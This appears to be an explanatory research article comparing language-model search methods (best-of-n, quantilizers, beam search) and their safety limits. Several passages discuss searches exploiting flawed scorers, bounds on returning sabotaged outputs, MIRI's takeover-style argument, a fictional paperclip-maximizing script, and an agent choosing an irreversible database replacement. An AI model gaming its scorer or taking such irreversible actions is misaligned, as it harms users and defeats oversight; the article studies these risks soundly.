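# Search strategies between independent sampling and agentic planning

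## What a language-model search consists of

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt gives different answers on different runs, and some are better than others. A search over the model's output spends extra computation to produce many candidates and uses a score to decide which to drop, develop or return. Researchers usually classify this as "test-time scaling", which *BudgetVerify* (2026) defines as spending additional computation when the model runs instead of changing the model's parameters.

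Language-model search covers methods that have little in common at the extremes. The simplest is to draw a hundred programs from a model, run a test suite over them and return one that passes, which looks like selecting from a finished set. At the other extreme, the model is wrapped in software that works through a live website, scores each page it reaches and backs out of dead ends. This looks a good deal like planning, in the sense of choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences against a goal. A series of small technical changes separates the two methods, and it isn't obvious which of those changes matter.

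### Generator, scorer, budget and unit

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) expresses generating and scoring an answer as r = R(f(t)). A language model f takes a prompt t and produces an answer, which an evaluator R gives a score r between 0 and 1, with higher scores for better answers. Since the output of f is random, two calls on the same t can give different values of r. A search adds a rule for how often to call f, on what input, and how to use the scores.

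The language model is the generator, which proposes the answers, steps or actions. The base distribution is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible output, given the original prompt and no search. These probabilities depend on settings as well as on the model. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe how a temperature setting sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, and how truncation rules, such as keeping only the k most likely tokens, set the rest to zero. An answer that needs one of the discarded tokens can then never be sampled.

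A scorer is any procedure that gives a candidate a number. It might be a test suite that reports the fraction of tests passed, a second model trained to predict correctness, a vote for the most common answer, or the generator itself, prompted to grade the candidate. A scorer that judges correctness is a verifier, and an exact verifier, such as a proof checker, accepts only candidates that satisfy its formal rules. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give a complete solution one score, from process reward models, which score each intermediate step.

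The score that a search maximizes is usually only a proxy for what people want. Misaki and colleagues point to MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions that withholds the final evaluation data, so a search can use only results on public data. Programming contests also hide test cases. When the score doesn't track true quality, more search can produce worse results. Hariri and colleagues note that a rule that always picks the highest-scoring candidate encounters more of the scorer's errors as the pool of candidates grows. Over-optimization is the point at which a higher score no longer means a better result. The tree-search survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists weak correlation between scorer and correctness among the conditions under which search degrades performance.

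The budget is the amount of sampling or computation a search may use on one problem. People measure it in generated tokens, scorer calls, expansions of a search tree or elapsed time, and the choice of unit can make one method look better than another. Checking also uses some of the budget, and some verifiers write a long argument before giving a verdict. For these verifiers, *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts N(1 + M) long generations for N candidates verified M times each. With 32 candidates and four checks each, 128 of the 160 generations are checks, so a comparison that counted only candidates would leave out four fifths of the generations.

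A common way to save compute is to rank candidates with a noisy score that takes little compute, then run a more compute-intensive verifier only on the few that look promising. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) aims to optimize this approach. The choice of what to verify can matter more than the number of checks. In an experiment in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), a configuration that verified everything used 64.0 verifier calls and reached 45.0% accuracy, while the full method, which chooses the intermediate states worth checking, used 44.8 calls and reached 55.2%.

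The remaining element is the unit of search, or what a single draw produces. Hariri and colleagues describe all possible outputs as a tree in which the prompt is the root, every partial text is a node, and every finished answer is a leaf. A search can draw whole answers and consider only the leaves, or draw reasoning steps of a sentence or so and compare branches before any is complete. According to Wei and colleagues, smaller units let the scorer steer more precisely but create more branches and require more computation. In some systems the unit is an action, such as a click or a shell command. The generator writes the action as text, a website or operating system carries it out, and the next draw starts from the result.

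### Search outside the model and deliberation inside it

An ordinary program runs the search in all of these arrangements. It calls the generator, stores the candidates with their scores, and applies a rule that a person wrote and can read. The generator does not need any representation of the search.

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 use extra computation differently, by writing a long chain of thought (reasoning in text) before answering. Their developers trained them to do this, largely by reinforcement learning, and the text may include a second attempt, a check or an abandoned approach. Hariri and colleagues class this as scaling along a single trajectory. The model has at most one unfinished text at any moment and no alternative to compare it against, so it can recover from an early mistake only by revising later in the same text. Wei and colleagues distinguish reward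 in reinforcement learning, which lastingly changes the model's parameters, from reward in a search, which guides work on one problem and is then discarded.

Search by an outside program is easy to combine with deliberation inside the model. For example, drawing 64 chains of thought from a reasoning model and voting on the answers counts as independent sampling, even if the model plans within each chain. The methods that follow are all searches by an outside program, so conclusions about them don't cover the model's own deliberation.

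### Seven kinds of search

In rough order of how much each draw depends on earlier draws, they are:

1. Independent sampling draws whole answers from the same prompt, with no influence of one on another, and a scorer picks among them at the end.
2. Beam search extends several partial answers a step at a time and keeps only the best-scoring few, so later draws continue from the survivors.
3. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of reasoning steps and passes each new score back up the branch, which shifts where the next attempt begins.
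4. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, applies tree search to formal mathematics, where an exact proof checker constrains every step.
5. Adaptive branching tree search uses the scores so far to settle whether the next draw should be a fresh answer or a revision of an old one.
6. Evolutionary program search puts high-scoring programs from earlier rounds into the prompt, so that each new program descends from a long line of selected ones.
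7. Tree search over real actions makes each draw depend on earlier scores and also on how a website or a piece of software responded.

The order is approximate in places, partly because practical systems mix methods. The most common mix is a search over partial answers followed by a vote or a ranking. Later outputs can also depend on earlier ones in more than one way. Beam search changes which partial answer the generator continues, while evolutionary search rewrites the generator's input.

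### Why the ordering matters

Some researchers hope to get very strong results from AI without building anything that pursues a goal. Eric Drexler argues for "open agencies", in which generative models propose diverse plans, separate critics help people select among them, and systems with narrow tasks carry out the chosen plan in increments. Goals are supplied as prompts, most outputs are discarded, and no single opaque agent combines the goal, the plan and the means of action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more recent version of this approach, a "Scientist AI" that would be highly effective but have no agency.

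Sampling many plans and filtering them looks like the clearest instance of this. But independent sampling is also the least adaptive search on the list, and developers are under constant pressure to replace it with something that finds better answers for the same money. Several language-model searches adapt the kind of tree search used in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a picture of AlphaZero's search to illustrate what an agent is. So a developer could start by sampling many plans and keeping the best, make a series of changes that each look like ordinary engineering, and end up with the kind of search that paper uses to illustrate an agent. Drexler's hope extends to the stronger searches if they are still filtering. Otherwise it is limited to what independent sampling can do, which may not be much.

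Filtering can come with a limited guarantee. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and returns a random one from the top fraction. According to a comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, choosing from the top 1/N is on average at most N times as bad as the base distribution, however badly the goal was specified. The discussion in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* sees limited value in this, because the method gains power only by moving away from the trusted distribution and needs many samples to do so. A thousand draws give about ten bits of selection, equivalent to halving the field ten times. *The murderous shortcut* adds that the guarantee offers little reassurance if most of the plans that meet a specification are unsafe. The bound also covers only one selection from a fixed distribution, and the comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* warns that it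 can fail over a series of linked episodes, where the harms may multiply. Adaptive searches select repeatedly from candidates shaped by earlier selections, so applying the bound to them would require a new argument.

Others think that whether a method filters or plans is the wrong test of its safety. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), locates the danger in plans rather than in agents. It argues that if someone picked a plan at random from all the possible plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans that succeed at very hard things tend to involve gathering resources and removing potential threats. This thought experiment has no agent, only a filter for success, so if the argument is right, showing that a method only filters would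 not show that it is safe. Applying the argument to language models requires the further premise that the plans they propose will resemble a random successful plan more than a human one. MIRI holds that current machine learning is heading that way, but the thought experiment by itself doesn't establish it.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a fictional story in which a user asks a text predictor for a better way to get a lot of paperclips. The model answers with a short script that queries it for ideas, queries it again for code to implement each idea, and runs the code. The disaster depends on somebody running the script, and the optimizing is done by the loop around the model, which has no wish for paperclips itself. A language model that would count as harmless by itself is one component of this search, so deciding whether the search is filtering or planning requires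 examining the model and the surrounding program together.

### Four questions to ask of any search

"Agentic" is too vague a word to place a particular algorithm, so it helps to ask narrower things.

A search is adaptive sampling if scores already seen affect what the generator samples next. Otherwise it is filtering, which accepts or rejects finished candidates without influencing how later ones are generated. Hariri and colleagues give a clean test for the simple case, in which no score on one unfinished candidate can affect another and candidates are brought together only after all of them are complete. Stopping early is a borderline case, because a program that quits once an answer passes its tests uses a score to decide whether to sample again, but any further sample comes from the same distribution.

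*Does the search score unfinished solutions for what they may lead to?* If the search will commit to a partial solution z, the ideal score for z is its continuation value, Q(z) = E[U(Y)], the average quality U of the finished answers Y that come from continuing z. A value estimate approximates this number, for example by finishing z several times and averaging the quality of the results. Some scores on partial solutions are not forecasts. Classic beam search ranks partial texts by their probability under the generator, and a process reward model may score only whether the steps so far look sound. The difference matters because a wrong forecast can make the search discard every branch that leads to a correct answer, and no later computation on the surviving branches can recover it.

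Most tree searches over reasoning don't have to predict how the world responds to actions. Wei and colleagues observe that the "environment" in these searches is just the growing text, so the new state is always the old text plus the added step. But if an action is a click on "submit order", the search has to either model what the site will do or click and find out.

A search can return to an earlier branching point only if its steps since then can be undone. A search program can delete a bad paragraph and go back using only computation. Agents that book travel or file changes to a shared code base, two examples in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), may be unable to undo their steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) includes a small test scenario in which an agent migrates a database. The agent can back up the data, alter the schema in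 increments, verify and deploy, or it can replace the schema outright, which is irreversible but is described in its instructions simply as faster. A scorer that measured only speed would favor the replacement, and a search that tried it on the live database to get a score could not return to try the other branch.

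## Independent sampling and a final filter

With independent sampling, the program never has to undo a step, because it doesn't act on any candidate until it has chosen one. In the simplest form, best-of-n, it draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, so all the optimization happens in that final comparison.

### Producing a right answer and recognizing it

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind had a language model write up to a million programs for a single programming contest problem. To get more varied programs, they asked for half in Python and half in C++ and varied the topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt. They ran each program on the example tests printed with the problem, which eliminated about 99% of the programs. They then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on further inputs and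 submitted at most ten, starting with the largest groups. In simulated contests, the system placed on average in the top 54.3% of human participants.

Two years later, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage, the fraction of problems for which at least one sample is correct, grows with repeated sampling. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, a DeepSeek coding model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each, and coverage reached 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Current models do far better in one attempt, but coverage rises with more attempts for the same mathematical reason.

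If each draw has probability p of being correct, all n draws fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, a single draw almost always fails, but 100 draws contain a correct answer about 63% of the time, and 300 draws about 95%. Coverage on a benchmark depends on how p varies between problems as well as on its average. If half the problems have p = 0.02 and the generator can never solve the other half, the average is still 0.01, but 100 draws cover only about 43% of problems, and no number of draws will cover more than 50%.

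Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, whether or not anyone could tell which one. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, one sample is right on average and 99 are wrong. A good test suite finds the right one immediately, but a majority vote misses it if any wrong answer appears twice, which is likely because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and learned reward models stopped improving after a few hundred samples, while coverage kept rising.

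### A puzzle solver with 29 candidates

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a more recent system that samples widely and then judges the results. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then has two guesses at applying the rule to a new grid.

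Land's program collects up to 29 candidates from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight candidates come from a text version of the puzzle, ten from a picture of it, and eleven from asking a model to write code that performs the transformation. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each judge reads the reasoning behind every candidate in one long prompt and picks the two answers it rates most likely to be right. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the two grids with the most points become the guesses.

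ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scored the system at 72.9% on puzzles that Land had not seen, at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. The next entry on its verified leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 54.2% when ARC Prize announced the result in February 2026. Land notes that newer single models had since narrowed the gap at much lower cost.

Land's own run on the public puzzles, which had also been used for tuning, shows separately how often the system generated a right answer and how often it selected one. Of 167 test grids, the candidate pool contained a right answer for 144 (86.23%), and the system solved 128 (76.65%). In 17 cases the judges passed over a right answer in the pool. They still solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have, for about 13% of the total cost. On one puzzle, twelve candidates agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another, and the judges picked the only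 correct candidate. On a different puzzle, the examples showed water flowing downward, and the test grid added walls that block it. The judges chose the majority answer, which ignored the walls.

No candidate sees another's answer, but candidates can still fail together because the models share assumptions. In one puzzle, a legend matches symbols to colors, and the solution requires reading it in the opposite way from the examples. All eight candidates drawn for that puzzle read it the same way as in the examples. This is consistent with the coverage formula, because p was close to zero for each candidate, so repeating the same draws would have achieved very little.

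Changing the form of the puzzle can help because it changes p. If the candidates have different success probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, coverage becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), so one generator with a decent chance of success can make up for many with none. On a puzzle whose rule resembles a magnifying lens, all eleven code candidates and seven of the eight text candidates failed, but seven of the ten image candidates solved it. Among the 130 grids for which the program drew all 29 candidates, 15 had right answers from only one of the three families (code, text or image).

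The legend puzzle also shows a weakness of early stopping. When the first eight candidates agree strongly, the program skips the other 21. It did this on 37 grids and got all of them right except the legend puzzle.

The code candidates are further from independent sampling. In the public run, a model could write a program, run it, inspect the output and revise it before settling on a grid. Feedback therefore affected later text within the same candidate, but never in other candidates. ARC Prize's official run used a privacy setting that disabled tool calls, so the model wrote each program in one go. The official score of 72.9% therefore comes from a method closer to independent sampling than the one behind Land's own 76%.

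The judges can also write their own grids. They did so 17 times, and one of these grids solved a puzzle on which all 29 candidates had failed. A judge that does this acts as a second generator rather than a filter, with the first generators' work in its prompt.

Land deliberately kept the candidates independent. In earlier versions, one call wrote hints for the next, or identified the objects in the grid and passed on a description, and the answers became more alike and worse on hard puzzles. Land observed this during development but did not run a controlled comparison of independent and sequential candidates at equal cost. Each headline score also comes from a single run.

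### How much a filter can change the odds

Best-of-n can't make a rare output common unless n is large. Suppose the base distribution gives probability p to some set of outputs, such as all answers that contain a particular kind of sabotage. Best-of-n can return a member of that set only if at least one of the n draws lands in it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is at most np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. If a single draw has a one-in-a-million chance of containing sabotage, the chance that best-of-100 returns sabotage is at most one in ten thousand.

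The derivation doesn't depend on the scorer, so the limit holds even if the scorer is broken or designed to look for sabotage. The probability in the middle of the argument is the coverage formula, so the same curve limits how often the search can return a brilliant answer or a disastrous one. A perfect scorer reaches the limit for good answers, and a malicious scorer reaches it for bad ones. The derivation does require the program to return one of the draws, so it doesn't cover a judge that writes its own answer.

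The np limit concerns one set of outputs at a time. To measure how far selection moves the whole distribution, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer the search might return, divide its probability under the search by its probability under the base distribution and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that the search returns. For best-of-n it is at most

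log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation replaces each answer with its rank u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. The rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. Ties lower the divergence because selection can't distinguish between tied answers, so the expression is an upper bound.

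At n = 16 the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (a nat is the natural-log version of a bit, equal to about 1.44 bits). This means the search typically makes the answers it returns about six times as likely as they were without it, and it can never make any answer more than sixteen times as likely. At n = 1,000 the bound is 5.9 nats, so more than sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

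A pass/fail test can make the shift even smaller. As n grows, the program becomes nearly certain to return a random passing answer. If half of all draws pass, each passing answer becomes at most twice as likely as before, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.7 nats) for any n.

### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a researcher at MIRI, sets this kind of limit in advance. MIRI's announcement of her paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. The stated goal leaves out something people care about, and a maximizer may find the outcome where that omission does the most damage.

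A quantilizer instead draws from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, in proportion to the outputs' base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

Its cost bound takes three lines to derive. Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, which nobody needs to know or be able to measure, as long as it is never negative. Write γ(y) for the base probability of y. The quantilizer returns y with probability γ(y)/q if y is in the top fraction and zero otherwise, so its probability of returning y is never more than γ(y)/q. Multiplying by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

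expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

If ordinary behavior does one dollar of unforeseen damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most a hundred dollars' worth on average. It reaches that limit when all the harmful outputs score in the top 1%.

The post *when to use quantilization* describes a teacher who writes down a reward but forgets some of the ways to fail. If the forgotten part can only subtract value, so that harm is never negative, the quantilizer gives the best guaranteed result. This also requires that the teacher has not forgotten mistakes they often make themselves, since those would already be frequent in the base distribution. If the forgotten part could also contain large benefits, the quantilizer would no longer be guaranteed to be best.

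A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N answers and returning a random one from the best qN. When qN = 1, this is best-of-n with n = 1/q. Neither best-of-n nor the exact quantilizer can then make an output more than n times as likely as it is under the base distribution. But when n is large, the best of n draws falls in the top 1/n of the base distribution only about 63% of the time, by the same calculation as for coverage. The rest of the time, best-of-n returns a more ordinary answer. It is therefore slightly milder than the quantilizer, and its divergence from the base distribution is about one nat below the quantilizer's, which is log n.

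One objection to quantilizers is that a thousand draws provide only about ten bits of selection. This objection is stronger for long outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes answers made of m independent parts whose rewards add up. Good and bad parts mostly cancel in a long answer, so nearly all long answers are close to average. The number of draws needed to raise the average reward per part by ε grows exponentially with mε². If a hundred draws achieve some improvement on a one-page answer, the same improvement per page on a two-page answer takes about ten thousand.

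The parts of a real answer depend on one another, and ten bits of selection can help a lot when the generator is already good. In the coverage example, a hundred draws and an exact verifier raised the success rate from 1% to 63% with fewer than seven bits. In that case, most of the capability and most of the risk come from the generator.

Quantilizers limit only the risk that selection adds, so the base distribution must itself be safe. Under the np bound, keeping the chance of a catastrophe below one in a thousand with best-of-1,000 requires a base probability below one in a million. Establishing that by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three million draws with no catastrophe, and testers would have to be able to recognize a catastrophe in a finished answer, including one that is a plan for running an agent. There may be some reason to trust a model that imitates human writing,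 because it resembles people. But training that makes a model more capable can also take it further from human behavior, so base risk may be hardest to establish for the generators that need only a little selection.

### More samples, worse answers

A search can stay well inside these limits and still return poor answers, because a learned scorer makes mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurement of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, ran best-of-n against the proxies, and used the large model to score the answers the proxies ranked highest.

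The proxy's score kept rising with n. The true score rose more slowly and, with the weaker proxies, eventually fell. The gain in true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence from the base distribution, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. In best-of-n, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so d increases slowly as n grows.

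Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why the decline happens. They bound the regret, which is how far the returned answer falls short, on average, of the answers from some better policy. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/n + √(n·ε²).

Here C measures how poorly the base distribution represents the better policy's answers, and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary draws. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can multiply the probability of any answer by up to n, including the answers the scorer gets most wrong. The mean squared error on returned answers can therefore be up to n times the error on ordinary draws. A scorer with a typical error of 0.01 on ordinary draws could have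 a typical error of 0.1 on the winners of best-of-100, and of 1, the full width of the scale, on the winners of best-of-10,000.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret does grow at this rate, so a tighter proof would not remove the second term. The same n controls both how hard the program searches for good answers and how heavily it relies on the scorer, and the best value for one may be bad for the other.

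Their correction, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. The program draws n answers and computes a threshold from their scores. Each answer above the threshold gets weight in proportion to how far above it is, and the rest get zero. The program then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. A very high score therefore makes an answer more likely to be returned, but not certain to be. A separate setting limits how much more likely any answer can become, so increasing n can't reduce performance below a fixed guarantee.

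The experiments used a small model, Phi-3-Mini, and 8,192 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n with a weak reward model lowered accuracy by 5.61% compared with a single draw, while the corrected method raised it by 0.87%. With the two strongest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, with best-of-n slightly ahead. The comparison somewhat favors the corrected method because Huang and colleagues tuned its caution setting but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A smaller n might have avoided much of the drop in accuracy.

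Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that a well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the corrected method in practice, even though the earlier theory rated it as suboptimal. They attribute the mismatch to what the theory measured. Because developers often train reward models on pairwise comparisons and evaluate answers the same way, Sriraman and Block replace average quality with the win rate, the probability that the returned answer beats an ordinary draw. They measure the scorer's error as the rate at which it gets such comparisons wrong.

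On this measure, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that only sample and score. Much of this result comes from the change of measure. The cases that made best-of-n look bad involve rare answers with extreme differences in quality, and a win rate measures how often an answer wins but not by how much. Ignoring the margin is reasonable for comparing chat replies but less reasonable for safety, because a rare answer that causes a disaster counts as one lost comparison, the same as a clumsy sentence.

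Best-of-n still over-optimizes on this measure when n is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw N answers and return a random one from the top 1/M, with M fixed in advance. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they derive it from a different optimization problem and don't cite Taylor. In their bound, the scorer's error is multiplied by M rather than N, and N appears only in a term of size 1/N, so extra samples do no harm. Someone still has to choose M. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when protection against excess samples isn't needed.

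The right amount of caution may also differ from prompt to prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that it depends on how the scores are distributed near the top. If very high scores are rare, caution wastes samples, and taking the highest-scoring candidate works well. If many candidates score close to the maximum, the top one is more likely to rank first because of scoring errors, and a more cautious rule is safer. Their method estimates the shape of the upper tail from the candidates' scores and adjusts the selection rule for each prompt. They report that it outperforms fixed rules on math, multiple-choice and human-preference tests, across a range of generators and reward models.

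## Beam search over partial answers

Best-of-n and its variants select only among complete answers. If a mistake in the second line of a proof ruins the forty lines after it, best-of-n still generates all forty. Beam search scores answers while the generator is writing them and prunes (stops developing) those with low scores.

The program keeps a fixed number b of partial answers, known as the beam, and repeats one cycle:

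1. The generator extends each partial answer on the beam in several ways.
2. The scorer rates every extension.
3. The program keeps the b extensions with the highest scores and deletes the rest.
4. The cycle starts again from the survivors, until they are complete.

With b = 1, beam search is greedy search, which always commits to the highest-scoring next piece. Suppose a generator opens an answer with "The" (probability 0.6) or "A" (0.4), and the likeliest ending has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy search commits to "The" and finishes with an answer of probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A beam of two keeps both openings and finds the more probable answer, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A wider beam delays the choice between partial answers, but as *Single-Queue Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) points out, beam search can't return to one it has discarded,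 even if those it kept turn out to be poor.

Because the scores decide which texts the generator continues, beam search is adaptive sampling. It no longer just filters.

### Wider beams and worse translations

Beam search was the usual way to generate sentences with neural translation systems. These systems give every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the source sentence and the translation so far. The score of a partial translation is the sum of the logarithms of its word probabilities, so the highest-scoring translation is the most probable one. At each step, the program tries every word after each partial translation it has kept, then keeps the b most probable results.

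A wider beam examines more translations and tends to find more probable ones. In the statistical systems that preceded neural ones, this usually improved quality too. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems on eight language pairs. Quality peaked at a beam width between 4 (Czech to English) and about 30 (English to Romanian), then fell in almost every case, mainly because the translations became too short. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000 and lost more than 20 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. At the wider setting, 37.3% of the translations were empty.

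The fault could have been in the score or in beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested which it was by finding the most probable translation exactly. Each added word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Their program could therefore abandon any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far. This saved enough work to find the most probable translation for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set.

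| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one.

An empty output wins because its probability has only one factor. If a good 22-word translation has a probability of 0.7 at each word, its total probability is 0.7²², or about 0.0004. The empty translation needs only an immediate end-of-sentence token, so it beats the good one if that token has a probability above 0.0004. Good translations may together have nearly all the probability, but there are so many that each has very little.

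*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports the same problem in a version of the language model GPT-2 adapted to write short stories. The empty output was the most probable one for 28.71% of inputs, so an exact search for the most probable story returns an empty one for those inputs. The empty output's probability averaged only 4 or 5 in ten thousand, however, so ordinary sampling would produce an empty story about once in 2,000 tries. By the np limit, best-of-10 would do so at most ten times as often, whatever scorer it used.

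The score still ranks translations of equal length fairly well, and the serious errors come from comparing different lengths. When Stahlberg and Byrne forced exact search to match the length of the human translation, it beat a beam of ten by 0.9 BLEU on the sentences they could test. Developers usually correct for length by dividing the score by it or adding a bonus for each word. In Murray and Chiang's experiments, a tuned bonus recovered 22 BLEU points with a beam of 1,000. Dividing by length stopped exact search from returning very short translations, but the result was still slightly worse than a plain beam of ten (36.4 BLEU against 37.0).

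Narrow beams gave good translations partly because they often failed to find the highest-scoring output. Stahlberg's review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compares this to "fighting fire with fire". Meister, Cotterell and Vieira offer another possible reason, summarized in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023). They hypothesize that a narrow beam favors sentences that spread their information evenly from word to word, and that such sentences communicate better. If so, translation quality depended on a preference that was not part of the score, and a more thorough search removed that preference.

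Good results at one level of search effort are therefore weak evidence that the score will still favor good outputs at a higher one. A developer who tested only with a beam of ten would have seen good translations and no sign that the highest-scoring output was often an empty string.

### Training a scorer for unfinished solutions

Beam search for mathematics usually extends each partial solution by a line or paragraph of reasoning at a time and scores the results with a process reward model. Training this model requires a label for each step of many example solutions.

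People can write the labels by hand. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a reward model on PRM800K, a public set of human labels, and found that even best-of-n could easily exploit the model. They suspect this was because GPT-4 had written the labeled solutions, which looked different from those of their own generator, a version of Google's PaLM 2.

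They therefore produced labels automatically. For each step in an example solution, the generator completes the solution several times from that point, and the label is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. If 4 of 16 completions are correct, the label is 0.25. A model trained on many such labels learns to predict the fraction from the text alone, so a search can use it on new problems with unknown answers. The model's score estimates the continuation value Q(z), where a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0.

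Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, also avoided sampling separate completions for each step. They sampled 50 or 100 whole solutions per training problem, marked each as right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a value model to predict the mark from the text so far. Because training minimizes squared error, the best prediction is the average mark, which is the chance that a solution starting this way ends correctly.

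A partial solution's average score can mislead a search that will try many continuations. Suppose the generator finishes correctly from some partial solution only once in 16 tries. The average score is only about 0.06, but a search that tried 100 independent continuations would find a correct one 99.8% of the time. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, define the value of a partial solution as whether any continuation reaches a correct solution. The most useful target lies somewhere between the average and this value, depending on how much of the budget remains, which a scorer trained on averages can't take into account.

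### When beam search beats best-of-n

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition problems from MATH, a high-school benchmark. With a budget of 16 and a branching factor of 4, for example, their program drew 16 first steps, kept the 4 with the highest scores, drew 4 continuations of each, and repeated this for up to 40 rounds. It then added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. Best-of-n used the same rule to choose among its finished solutions.

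Beam search clearly outperformed best-of-n at small budgets. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew toward 256 solutions, and it often did worse than best-of-n.

The overall result averages over large differences between questions. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 samples. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest level.

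On easy problems, most candidates are already sound, so a scorer can improve little, and further selection mostly favors irrelevant features that the scorer rewards. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare enough that even imperfect guidance helps. On the hardest problems, the scorer has hardly any correct steps to select.

The failed searches showed clear signs of over-optimization. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others had only one or two steps. The bias toward short outputs seen in translation had therefore appeared again with a completely different scorer.

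A variant called lookahead search was meant to improve the forecasts. Before scoring a step, the generator wrote up to k further steps, and the score after the last one became the score of the original step. With the same compute, lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods. Snell and colleagues take this partly as a sign that the strongest optimizer exploits the scorer most. But a search with k = 3 generates four times as much text per candidate, so it keeps far fewer candidates with the same compute, and the comparison doesn't show whether exploitation or having fewer candidates explains the result.

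Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-64 with only 16 solutions. That count excludes the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty.

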